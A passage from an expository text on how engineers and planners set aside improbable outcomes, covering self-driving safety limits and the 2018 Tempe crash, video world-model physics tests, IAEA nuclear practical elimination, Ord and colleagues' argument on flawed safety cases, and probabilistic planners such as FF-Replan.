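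The definition combines the two filters. "Technically possible" excludes what is physically impossible, and "a credible or measurable rate" sets a probability threshold, but without a number for ε. The threshold narrows the possibilities more than the physical limit does. The presentation lists published pedestrian speeds, which range from a maximum of 1.8 m/s for walking in a laboratory to 12.4 m/s for running, close to the top speed of an Olympic sprinter. In three seconds, a pedestrian would cover about 5 m at the first speed and 37 m at the second. A car that used only the physical limit would have to slow down for anyone within 37 m of its lane.

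The standard specifies which quantities need a limit in each of a set of traffic scenarios. When the automated car is behind another car, the quantity is the other car's braking. When a pedestrian is crossing, the quantities include speed, rate of turning and response time. The standard leaves further refinement to regulators or manufacturers (*An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving*, 2024). In January 2022, the working group knew of only two such values in regulation. German rules let an automated car assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s², and a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping classifies any braking by the automated car itself above 5 m/s² as an emergency maneuver.

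Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had wanted regulators to make these decisions. According to IEEE's 2022 presentation, the working group that drafted the standard had members representing governments, manufacturers, mobility companies, suppliers and universities. By May 2026 the eight active voting members were all companies, including Waymo, Nvidia, Uber and Zoox, and regulatory agencies attended occasionally as observers (IEEE, 2026). That month the group published an amendment, 2846a, that covers more scenarios and road users.

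*Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) derives limits on road users' behavior from almost three hours of drone video of a university campus in Aachen, with 1,124 vehicles and 7,101 pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. For each scenario, the limit is the largest value in the recording. In 328 cases of one vehicle following another, the hardest braking by the vehicle in front was 2.0 m/s².

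This is far too low to serve as a general limit. If the rear car in the earlier example relied on it, a gap of about 2.2 m would count as safe. This figure is calculated directly from the two cars' motion, because the RSS formula assumes that b_max is larger than b_min. The method also gives only a weak guarantee. If the 328 cases and the next one are independent draws from the same source, the chance that the next driver brakes harder than all of them is 1 in 329. Over the next 1,000 cases, the chance that at least one exceeds the limit is 1,000/1,328, or about 75%.

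Certad and colleagues' limits also depend on the scenario. For pedestrians moving alongside the road, the highest sideways speed in 4,416 cases was 0.22 m/s. Pedestrians crossing the road move sideways much faster, but they fall under a separate scenario with its own limits. A planner using these limits must therefore detect that someone is crossing before it can allow for their speed.

### The Tempe crash

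On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a street at a place without a crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the software had recorded. The car, a modified Volvo SUV, was traveling at about 44 mph, almost exactly the 20 m/s of the RSS example. This sequence comes from NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

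| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
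| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's own lane |

Radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detected her 0.4 seconds later, but the software failed to predict her movement correctly. It predicted an object's path from the object's previous positions and a typical goal for its class. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, had the goal of moving along that lane. An object of class "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions. It therefore repeatedly treated the pedestrian as standing still or traveling along the road, while she walked steadily across it.

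The software never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB explains that she was crossing away from a crosswalk, and that the system's design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, but it could still have predicted her crossing from her observed speed if it had continuously classified her as a pedestrian.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Its designers had defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. The software then suppressed braking for one second, a delay the company had added because it worried that false alarms would cause violent maneuvers. After that second, braking within those limits could no longer prevent the collision, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.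 The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, with the car traveling at 39 mph.

Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 50 m from the point of impact when the software first classified her as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before the crash. From that speed, it could stop in about 42 m while staying within the limits of 7 m/s² for deceleration and 5 m/s³ for jerk. If the software had made a correct prediction at that moment, the car could have stopped without triggering the emergency procedure. By 1.2 seconds before the crash, it was only about 22 m away.

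The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road, rather than the software, as the probable cause. She was distracted by her phone, and the NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The contributing factors included the company's inadequate risk assessment and supervision of operators, the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB also found that the company did not adequately manage the known risk of the system's limitations, including its inability to classify and predict the path of a pedestrian crossing midblock.

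The model left out jaywalking, like the removed steps in the commuter's example. Jaywalking is physically possible, and nothing in the report suggests that engineers had estimated its probability and found it negligible. The software had no goal it could assign to a person that would take them across the road at that place, so lowering ε would have changed nothing. The rule for "other" objects is also a version of the common sense law of inertia. Under this rule, the software treated any object it could not identify as stationary, even after the sensors had detected the object in several different places.

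A limit based on physics would have worked better here. If the planner had allowed for any unidentified object moving in any direction at brisk walking speed, the outcomes it considered would have included her actual path. But it would also have had to allow for lampposts and parked cars moving into the car's lane, and the company was already struggling with false alarms. After the crash, the company made a simpler fix, changing the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes. It also allowed maximum braking to reduce the force of a collision that the car could no longer avoid.

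Following IEEE 2846 would not by itself have exposed the fault, because the standard limits which pedestrian movements a car must consider once it has classified someone as a pedestrian. According to IEEE's working group page, perception and prediction errors are outside the standard's scope, and the standard does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

### Limits that a model learns from video

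Engineers wrote the rules of RSS and the list of goals in the Uber system. A planner can instead learn what is possible from data. *Partially Observable Task and Motion Planning with Uncertainty and Risk Awareness* (Curtis, Matheos and colleagues, 2024) describes a planner for robot arms that learns the probabilities of outcomes, though engineers still list the possible effects. For picking up an object, they list two uncertain effects, that the object may break and that the robot may end up holding it. The planner then simulates the action to learn how often each of the four combinations occurs.

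A *world model*, a neural network often trained on video, works without the list. It generates what will happen next from an image and a description or an action. Nothing in a typical video model marks an outcome as impossible. If training has worked, the model hardly ever generates a ball passing through a wall. The difference between physical exclusion and negligible probability therefore disappears, and both depend on the data.

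In 2025, models were still poor at recognizing impossible events. *IntPhys 2* (2025) tested them on four principles that children grasp early: objects continue to exist when out of sight, keep their properties, move along continuous paths, and don't pass through each other. The models had to tell possible from impossible events in computer-generated scenes. Most scored around 50%, about the same as guessing, while people were almost perfect.

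Tests of video generators in 2026 gave mixed results. Upadhyay, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldBench*, tested one physical concept at a time and found that every model lacked the consistency needed for reliable interactions. Another test, Physics-IQ, compares generated video with film of real events. According to *GEOPHYS* (2026), it has 198 scenarios. In each, the model continues three seconds of video, and researchers compare the result with five seconds of film they held back. The score combines four measures of where things move.

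*Physics-IQ Verified* (2026), a corrected version from June, gives Grok Video 34.8 out of 100 and Cosmos3-N 29.1. Cosmos3-N scored 23.3 with a different style of prompt, so the result depends partly on how the tester describes the scene. By October, *World Models Need a Physical Registry* (2026) reported scores of up to 43.6 for its own fine-tuned models when they started from a single image and 45.1 from video. A model can lose points even for physically possible motion, such as a ball bouncing right when the real one bounced left.

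Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, avoid this problem by measuring physical relationships inside the generated video that can be checked without knowing its scale. For example, a ball launched at 45° that lands at its starting height should rise to a quarter of the horizontal distance it travels. Its maximum height is v²·sin²θ/(2g) and its range is v²·sin(2θ)/g, so their ratio is tan(θ)/4. Launch speed and gravity cancel out, and a tester can measure both distances in pixels. In other tasks, two pendulums of equal length must swing with the same period whatever their weights, and a wheel that rolls without slipping must move forward at a speed equal to its rate of turning times its radius.

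The exam has 40 tasks in mechanics, optics, fluids, heat, electromagnetism and related areas. Eight models, including Seedance-2.5, Cosmos3-Super and HunyuanVideo-1.5, each generated four videos per task, 1,280 in total. Visual consistency, such as objects not vanishing, makes up 15% of the score. Physical measurements make up the other 85%, but count only if consistency reaches 80. The best model scored 57.76 out of 100, which means its physical component averaged about 50 if its videos were perfectly consistent.

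These results contrast sharply with those on WorldModelBench, which tests for five kinds of violation, including breaches of Newton's laws and solid objects passing through each other. The *Qwen-RobotWorld Technical Report* (2026) gives scores of 4.80 out of 5 for Veo3, 4.84 for Sora2 and 5 for Kling26. These scores are not directly comparable with those from Gao and colleagues' exam, which covered different models. The two tests also measure different things, since a video can be free of glaring violations and still get the height of a throw or the period of a pendulum wrong. Such quantities matter to a planner that has to decide whether 43 m is enough.

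### What a learned limit guarantees

RSS guarantees that the car won't cause a collision if other road users stay within the stated limits and the car knows where they are. Anyone can read and dispute those limits. A good test score for a world model supports a weaker claim about how often the model was right on a particular kind of scene. Four videos per task can reveal common errors but provide little evidence about rare ones. Even a model that gets a task wrong half the time has a one-in-sixteen chance of getting all four videos right.

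Physics tests also don't show whether a world model generates everything that can happen. They only penalize it for generating what cannot. A model in which pedestrians always wait at the curb breaks no law of physics and could score perfectly on tests with pendulums and projectiles, but it has the same gap as the software in Tempe. Filtering the output doesn't close this gap. *GEOPHYS* generates 16 videos for each scenario and uses a measure of physical plausibility to choose among them. This can remove an impossible outcome, but it can't add a pedestrian stepping out if none of the 16 videos shows it.

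In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues raised another difficulty that applies to simulators in general. Suppose a simulator predicts the accident rate of one driving policy to within one in a billion. The developers then change the policy, and with probability 10⁻⁸ the new one makes an odd move that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. The simulator may never have modeled how people react to that move, because the old policy never made it. Its accuracy for the old policy doesn't carry over to the new one. Planning makes this worse, because a planner picks the plan that looks best in the model and so tends to favor plans whose dangers the model underestimates.

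The same caution applies to using a world model to generate rare collisions for testing. Such a collision is useful only if it could really happen, and how often the model generates it is not evidence of how often it occurs on the road. (Sampling rare events more often and correcting for it is a subject of the tiger problem below.)

Designers can combine the two approaches by having a learned planner propose a maneuver and a separate program check it against written limits. RSS allows this because its rules don't depend on how the planner works. The check restores the conditional guarantee, but it still relies on sensors and learned classifiers for the positions and speeds of other road users.

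Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' answer is redundancy. If two independent sensor systems each miss an object once in about 32,000 hours, both miss it in the same hour about once in a billion hours, and developers can test each system with about 100,000 hours of recorded driving. This calculation holds only if the systems fail independently. Fog or an unusual object may defeat both at once, and then the joint failure rate can be far closer to one in 32,000 than to one in a billion. In Tempe, radar and lidar both detected the woman, which would have counted as a success for redundancy, but both misclassified her.

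## Nuclear safety: ruling out an accident by physical argument

Uber's engineers changed their software after the crash in Tempe, but the designers of a nuclear power plant cannot wait for its worst accident to learn what they left out. They have to show in advance that it will not happen. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes safety standards that most of its member states build into their national rules. It accepts two kinds of argument for setting an accident aside: physical exclusion and a demanding version of negligible probability.

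### What practical elimination requires

Paragraph 2.13 of the IAEA's design standard, SSR-2/1 (Rev. 1), requires designers to "practically eliminate" any sequence of events that would lead to an early or a large release of radioactive material. A release is early if people outside the plant need protection but probably won't get all of it in time, and large if measures limited in area and duration are not enough to protect them.

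The IAEA's 2024 guide *Design Extension Conditions and the Concept of Practical Elimination* (SSG-88) defines practical elimination, which applies only to sequences that could lead to such a release and that "cannot be mitigated by reasonably practicable means". Designers must use safety provisions in the plant's design and operation to demonstrate that each of these sequences is either "physically impossible" or, "with a high level of confidence, extremely unlikely to arise".

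Nuclear designers start from the worst outcomes, unlike a planner that fixes ε before looking at the values. They list every sequence of events that could lead to those outcomes and need a reason to drop each sequence. They group the sequences into types, such as a burst reactor vessel, a hydrogen explosion inside the containment building, or a leak that bypasses the building.

To claim that an accident sequence is physically impossible, designers must show that the laws of nature, acting on the plant's inherent characteristics, prevent it. The claim can't rest on active components or operator actions, so it succeeds only in a few specific cases. If a reactor core melts while the cooling system is still at high pressure, for example, molten material can spray into the containment building and heat it violently. In a pressurized heavy water reactor, the fuel sits in many separate tubes, which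 fail quickly when the fuel overheats. This releases the pressure before much of the core has melted, so the spray is physically impossible. A reactor with a single large pressure vessel has no such weak point, and its designers have to add valves to release the pressure. Because an operator or an active component has to open those valves, the designers can claim only that the spray is extremely unlikely.

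Even a sound physical argument covers only the conditions it describes. Designers of light water reactors choose a core in which a rise in power slows the chain reaction, which rules out a runaway surge in normal operation. But in some meltdowns the control rods melt and run down before the fuel does. If water without boron, a neutron absorber, then floods the core, the chain reaction could restart. The IAEA treats this as a separate sequence, and designers have to show that it is extremely unlikely.

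The evidence for that second route is mostly about engineering. No safety system could cope with a burst reactor vessel, so designers must show that the vessel will not burst. They have to pick suitable materials, make the metal as free of defects as possible and able to tolerate those that remain, know how defects grow, and inspect the vessel throughout its life. A calculation of the probability of fracture may support this evidence but can't replace it.

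### Why a low number is not enough

According to the IAEA, meeting a probability target does not excuse designers from further engineering analysis or from adding reasonable safeguards. A small chance of a core melting, for example, is no reason to leave the containment building unprotected against a molten core.

Part of the reason is how analysts calculate such numbers. They usually list the combinations of failures that would cause the accident, estimate the probability of each failure, and add up the results. The total covers only the combinations they thought of. It also depends on the physics of molten cores, which researchers only partly understand because there have been few experiments.

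Operating experience can't confirm such low probabilities either. If an accident has a probability of 10⁻⁷ per reactor per year, a fleet of 400 reactors would have one every 25,000 years on average. If the probability were a hundred times higher, the fleet would still have an 82% chance of running for fifty years without an accident.

The IAEA also wants designers who rely on probabilities to compare their target with the total probability of all sequences. Twenty sequences with a probability of 10⁻⁷ each would together exceed a target of 10⁻⁶, although each is well below it. Jensen and Andersen limited the total probability they discarded from their medical tables for the same reason.

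Practical elimination also stops short of full pruning. The designers may set a sequence aside, but the authorities must still prepare for an emergency.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

A safety analysis gives the probability of an accident on the assumption that the analysis is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how much that assumption can matter. Let X be the accident and let A mean that the safety argument is sound. The probability that a decision-maker needs is

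P(X) = P(X|A)·P(A) + P(X|not A)·P(not A).

The safety report supplies only P(X|A). Suppose it gives a probability of 10⁻⁹, the chance that the argument is flawed is 10⁻⁴, and the chance of the accident if it is flawed is 10⁻³. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.9999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁷,

about a hundred times the reported figure. Nearly all of this comes from the second term. If the accident did happen, the odds would be about 99 to 1 that the argument had been flawed. A threshold of 10⁻⁸ would discard the accident on the report's figure but keep it after the correction.

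Keeping the other two numbers fixed and changing only the report's claim shows when the correction matters.

| Claimed probability | Probability after allowing for a flawed argument |
|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1.01 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0 (physically impossible) | 1.00 × 10⁻⁷ |

Once the claimed probability is below about 10⁻⁷, lowering it further barely changes P(X). *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), on how courts should handle such claims, cites a talk at Oxford in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano put the chance of a black-hole disaster at a particle collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. With the numbers above, replacing a claim of 10⁻⁹ with 10⁻⁴⁰ would lower P(X) by about 1%.

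The last row matters most for physical exclusion, which was meant to work whatever the stakes. A proof of impossibility shows only that P(X|A) = 0, so the stakes still matter because the proof could be wrong. This also suggests why the IAEA is right to prefer physical impossibility even though it does not make the risk zero. An argument that doesn't depend on valves, pumps or operators can fail in fewer ways, so P(not A) is lower. On the other route, "extremely unlikely" describes P(X|A), while "with a high level of confidence" also concerns whether A holds.

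Ord and colleagues divide A into three parts. The underlying theory must be adequate (T), the model that applies it to the case must be adequate (M), and the calculations must be correct (C). Treating calculation errors as independent of the other two gives

P(A) = P(T)·P(M|T)·P(C).

If the theory has a one in 10,000 chance of being inadequate, and the model and the calculations each have a one in 1,000 chance of failing, then P(not A), the probability that the argument is unsound, is about 0.2%. Checking the model and the calculations would lower this probability, but a sounder theory would hardly change it.

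### How often arguments fail

To estimate P(not A), Ord and colleagues start with retractions. Journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers in MEDLINE, a database of biomedical research. Cokol and others used a statistical model to estimate that the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Most retractions were for honest mistakes, and a paper can have a serious flaw without being retracted.

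People also make mistakes in simple arithmetic. Studies of hospital drug charts imply dose errors in about 1 to 2% of cases, even though lives depend on the dose. Ord and colleagues assume that risk analysts do better, and suggest a rate of one mistake per thousand simple calculations. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying. Software errors can also stay hidden for a long time. A bug in a standard search routine in the Java programming language appeared only with very large lists and went unnoticed for nine years.

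These figures make 10⁻⁴ look optimistic for a long argument, but they are an imperfect guide. A rounding error in a medical paper rarely overturns its conclusion, and physicists checking whether a machine could destroy the Earth will probably take more care than the average author. The definition of a flaw also has to stay the same throughout the formula. If every misprint counts as a flaw, P(not A) is high but P(X|not A) is low, because most misprints are harmless. Using a broad definition for the first number and a narrow one for the second would exaggerate the risk.

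The retraction and error rates don't help estimate P(X|not A), the probability of an accident if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what value to give it, yet the result depends on it as much as on the probability that the argument is flawed. If P(X|not A) were 10⁻⁸ instead of 10⁻³ in the example, the second term would shrink to 10⁻¹² and the reported 10⁻⁹ would stand. If a proof of safety fails, the decision-maker is left with whatever probability seemed right without it, which may be substantial for a bomb of a new design and is minute for most everyday actions.

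The paper also responds to several objections. One is that a flaw could just as well mean that the true risk is lower than reported. This is true for middling probabilities, but when the reported probability is 10⁻⁹, almost any other value is higher. Another is that no argument is certain, so some doubt always remains. A second, independent argument for the same conclusion can reduce that doubt.

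A more troubling objection is that the formula seems to prohibit everything, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do this, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause the disaster, and the two risks cancel. The lightning in the commuter's example cancels for the same reason. The reply works only if there is no reason to think one choice is more likely to cause the disaster, so it doesn't help with a reactor, where a particular mechanism connects running the plant to the accident.

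The formula also applies to the paper that proposes it. In Ord and colleagues' example, P(not A) and P(X|not A) are both 10⁻³, which raises a claimed probability of 10⁻⁹ to about 10⁻⁶. If there is a 90% chance that their reasoning is wrong and the report's figure should stand, the estimate becomes 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about 10⁻⁷, which is still a hundred times the report's figure. This argument is persuasive to a point, but it assumes that 10⁻⁶ is the right answer if the method is sound, and that again depends on a guess about P(X|not A).

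### Particle colliders

Ord and colleagues developed their argument with colliders in mind. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven in the United States, some people feared it might produce a *strangelet*, a hypothetical clump of matter that could convert ordinary atoms into more of itself until it consumed the Earth.

The main reply was that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have struck the Moon for billions of years without destroying it, often at higher energies than any collider reaches. But the comparison isn't exact, because debris from a cosmic ray hitting the Moon moves very fast and may pass through without interacting, whereas a head-on collision in a machine can leave slow debris. Dar, De Rujula and colleagues therefore looked at cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space. Any strangelets from these collisions would slow down and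 end up in newly forming stars, so the rate at which stars explode limits how many strangelets there can be. This limit put the risk below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year of operation.

The calculation takes about 30 steps. If each has a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.9999³⁰, or about 0.3%. That is more than a million times the risk calculated in the argument.

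In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the argument. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it looks, because if such disasters were common, the only observers would be on planets that had escaped them, and they would see much the same thing as we do. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this effect and arrived at a risk below 10⁻¹² per year, lower than the original bound. The physicists had made a harmless error in probability by overrating one piece of evidence. The RHIC case therefore supports a high P(not A), but it also shows that a flawed argument can have a true conclusion.

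Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva might create a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth. In 2008, Giddings and Mangano argued first that several physical theories imply such a black hole would evaporate almost at once. If it did not, it would probably keep an electric charge. In that case, the Earth and other bodies would already have stopped similar black holes made by cosmic rays, with no ill effects. If black holes were both stable and neutral, either they would take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will naturally last, or they would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

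The disaster can happen only if all of these arguments fail. Three independent arguments that each had a 1% chance of failing would all fail only once in a million cases. The LHC arguments share some physics, so the chance that they all fail is higher, but they are still much better structured than a chain of 30 steps, where one error can break the conclusion.

Ord and colleagues still thought the case incomplete. With 6.5 billion people alive, a risk of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ amounts to about 1,000 expected deaths. If that were the limit and P(not A) were 10⁻⁴, P(X|not A) would have to be below 0.15%, and they saw no argument for a figure that low. There was no argument for a higher one either. The LHC has since run for years without a disaster, but this does little to settle the question, because we would expect the same whether the risk were 10⁻⁷ or 10⁻⁴⁰.

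### Igniting the atmosphere

During the Manhattan Project, the American program to build the first atomic bomb, some physicists wondered whether the bomb might set off fusion in the air and burn the whole atmosphere. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reports, citing a 1991 interview with the physicist Hans Bethe, that they knew before the first test, in July 1945, that this was impossible. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the calculation at Los Alamos in August 1946.

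Air is mostly nitrogen. If a bomb heats it enough, nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy. The reaction spreads if each newly heated region gains more energy from fusion than it loses. Electrons in the hot gas give off radiation, which carries energy away because air is transparent to it. The three physicists compared the energy gained with the energy lost over a range of temperatures.

"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" deliberately overestimates the danger that a nuclear explosion would ignite the air, because it was not known how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. It assumes that nuclei react whenever they touch, that each reaction releases as much energy as the most energetic one considered likely, and that all of this energy stays where it is produced. Even under these assumptions, the air would lose more energy to radiation than it gained from fusion at every temperature.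 The margin is uncomfortably small near 10 MeV, which is over 100 billion degrees, but a bomb that could heat enough air to that point would need a volume of more than 1,000 cubic meters. In a region that large, the radiation would also collide with electrons on its way out and carry off still more energy.

They still left open a remote possibility that the air could burn in some more complicated way, and they asked for further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. In Ord and colleagues' terms, the exaggerated assumptions protected the calculation against errors in its inputs, but not against a model that had left out a way for the air to burn. Later work filled much of that gap. In 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood at the Livermore laboratory found that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction. For the sea to explode, it would need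 about twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as it contains, and a bomb of 20 million megatons to start the reaction.

The physicists could therefore rule out the accident, but their argument had been less secure in 1945. That October, Teller wrote to Enrico Fermi that the risks had been greater at the first test because the physicists had to extrapolate further from known facts.

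### Castle Bravo

On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in the Marshall Islands, in a test called Castle Bravo. According to Ord and colleagues, its designers at Los Alamos expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it released 15. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers counted on lithium-6 to produce tritium, which fuses easily, and treated lithium-7 as inert. In the explosion, fast neutrons broke lithium-7 apart, which produced more tritium and released further neutrons. (Ord and colleagues call this decay, but lithium-7 is stable unless something hits it.)

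As Ord and colleagues note, the bomb's designers understood the theory involved, but their model of the reactions was too narrow. It treated lithium-7 as inert, so no route in the model led to a 15-megaton yield, just as no goal in Uber's software led across the road. The designers had therefore excluded that yield without estimating its probability. A more careful calculation within the same model would have made their answer more precise, but it would still have been wrong.

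The 1946 and Bravo calculations are useful to compare because both came from Los Alamos and dealt with fusion. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller assumed in 1946 that nitrogen would react as readily as possible, so if they were wrong about it, the air was likely to be safer than they had calculated. The Bravo team assumed that lithium-7 would not react at all, so any mistake about it could only increase the yield. A designer who wants an accurate prediction may have good reason to leave out a reaction that seems unimportant, but someone deciding how far away the fishing boats should be needs to assume that any material that might react will.

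### Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake off Japan sent a tsunami over the defenses of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant. The plant lost the power it needed for cooling, and three reactor cores melted.

No law of nature ruled out such a wave. Designers protect a plant against tsunamis up to a chosen height and accept that a higher one may overwhelm it. At Fukushima, this threshold was too low. That was a failure to judge probability, but it was also a failure of deciding not to look, because estimates of a higher tsunami existed before the accident and the plant's operator, TEPCO, did not act on them.

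An unresolved estimate of this sort changes P(not A) directly. As an illustration, suppose a safety case puts the chance of a disastrous flood at one in 100,000 per year, while a rival estimate puts it at one in 1,000. Someone who gives the rival estimate only a 10% chance of being right should use

0.9 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.1 × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁴,

which is eleven times the original figure. General error rates for scientific papers are no longer needed at that point, because there is specific evidence that this argument may be wrong. The operator can't justify waiting by saying that the higher estimate is probably mistaken, since the calculation already assumes that it is.

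The IAEA revised its design standard after the Fukushima accident (IAEA, 2016). The description of the revised standard, *Safety of nuclear power plants*, says that the review found no significant weakness in the IAEA's requirements and led to only a small set of amendments. That fits the view that the main failure at Fukushima was in how people applied the rules. Still, some of the amendments affect how designers treat improbable events. Plants must now have a margin against natural hazards more severe than those they were designed for, and connections for mobile pumps and generators in case the permanent equipment fails. SGH's *Evaluation of Design Robustness of Nuclear Installations Against External Hazards* (2024) lists among the lessons the need to avoid *cliff edge effects*, in which a slightly stronger hazard causes a far worse accident. For example, water that does little harm just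 below the top of a wall can flood every generator behind it at once if it rises slightly higher.

According to the IAEA's 2024 guide, designers cannot always estimate with enough confidence how often a natural hazard of a given size occurs. In that case, they should add a margin to the design level and work out what would happen if the hazard reached that higher level, instead of trying to assign a frequency to each level. This allows them to examine an outcome without first agreeing on its probability. However, they still have to choose the size of the margin, and an old estimate plus a margin may be lower than a newer estimate that nobody has taken into account.

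## FF-Replan: planning for one outcome per action

Nuclear designers start from a disaster and spend years working backward to its possible causes. A planner for a delivery truck or a robot may have only seconds, so it works forward from the present and stops once it has planned for enough of what could happen. Researchers in automated planning have defined "enough" in several ways. The one that takes the least computation is to plan for a single outcome of each action. FF-Replan, which does this, won an international competition.

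### Stopping when failure is unlikely enough

*Epsilon-Safe Planning* (Goldman and Boddy, 1994) describes a method in which the user chooses ε and the planner looks for a plan that reaches the goal with a probability of at least 1 − ε.

The planner first finds a sequence of actions that works if everything goes well. The plan branches wherever an action has several outcomes, and the probability of a branch is the product of the probabilities of the outcomes along it. The planner adds up the probabilities of the branches that reach the goal. It keeps working on the most probable unfinished branch until this total reaches 1 − ε, then leaves the remaining branches without a plan.

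Like Jensen and Andersen's cutoff, this limits the total probability the planner ignores. But it treats all failures alike, so missing a day's skiing counts as much as dying in the snow. Goldman and Boddy agreed that maximizing expected utility is the right ideal. They chose a failure limit because engineers of risky systems often use one when they can't or don't want to put a value on every outcome.

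The method also needs to combine probabilities correctly. In Goldman and Boddy's example, a skier can take one road to Snowbird or another to Park City. There is a blizzard with probability 0.1. Each road is clear with probability 0.1 in a blizzard and 0.999 otherwise, so the probability that a given road is clear is

0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.999 = 0.9091.

With ε = 0.01, one road is not enough. If the planner treats the roads as independent, the probability that both are closed is 0.0909², or about 0.008, and a plan to try Snowbird and then Park City seems good enough. But the same storm can close both roads. If they are independent only once we take the weather into account, the probability that both are closed is

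0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.001² ≈ 0.081.

This is nearly ten times the first estimate and eight times the limit the user set. The second road adds only one percentage point to the chance of skiing, instead of eight. If the first road is closed, there is a 99% chance of a blizzard and only an 11% chance that the second road is open.

Goldman and Boddy solve this by building a network of probabilities alongside the plan, with both roads depending on the weather. The planner can then consider listening to the radio first and flying to Switzerland if there is a blizzard. It also needs a rule against plans in which the skier hears a bad forecast, ignores it and keeps listening until a better one comes. The network accounts only for the common causes its designers include, so if they forget the blizzard, the planner treats the roads as independent again.

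### Determinize, plan, act, replan

*FF-Replan* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007) describes a planner that ignores probabilities while it searches for a plan. The planner first uses *determinization*, which replaces an action's possible outcomes with ones it treats as certain. It then passes the simplified problem to FF (Fast-Forward), a fast planner for problems without chance, which returns a complete sequence of actions.

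FF-Replan works out which state each step should lead to and stores these states in a table with the action to take in each. It then takes the first action and observes the resulting state. If that state is in the table, it takes the stored action. Otherwise, it calls FF again from that state. It continues this way until it reaches the goal.

FF-Replan has two versions. The *single-outcome* version keeps only one outcome of each action, usually the most probable. If a robot arm picks up a block with probability 0.75 and drops it on the table with probability 0.25, this version plans as if the arm never drops a block.

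The *all-outcomes* version replaces the action with two, "pick up and hold" and "pick up and drop", and lets FF choose between them. This keeps every outcome but discards the probabilities, so FF plans as if it could control outcomes that are actually random. For example, if the block has to end up on the table, FF may plan to drop it, which takes one action instead of two. Yoon and colleagues suspect that such shortcuts helped FF solve large block-stacking problems faster.

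If the commuter used the single-outcome version, she would expect an open gate every morning and make a new plan on the one morning in ten when it was shut. She would lose ten minutes but still get to the station.

The formula for the error from pruning, δ(A − B), shows why this can work even when δ is as large as 0.1. Replanning doesn't change δ, but it raises B, the average value of the dropped outcomes, because the agent can choose new actions after an unexpected outcome. Replanning can't help at a *dead end*, a state from which no sequence of actions leads to the goal.

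### The competitions of 2004 and 2006

At the first International Probabilistic Planning Competition, in 2004, a server simulated the world. The planner sent an action, and the server picked an outcome at random and sent back the new state. Each planner had 15 minutes per problem to make up to 30 attempts.

The single-outcome version of FF-Replan won. Its results on the twenty problems, as listed by Yoon and colleagues, add up to 414 successes in 600 attempts at reaching the goal, compared with 256 for the best rival that used neither human hints nor learning.

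Fourteen of the problems involved stacking blocks or delivering boxes. If an action failed, a block fell on the table or a truck arrived in the wrong city, and the planner could try again. FF-Replan succeeded in every attempt on twelve of these problems and in none on the other two, apparently because FF was too slow. It did much worse on four of the remaining six problems:

| Problem | Single-outcome version | All-outcomes version | Best other planner |
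|---|---|---|---|
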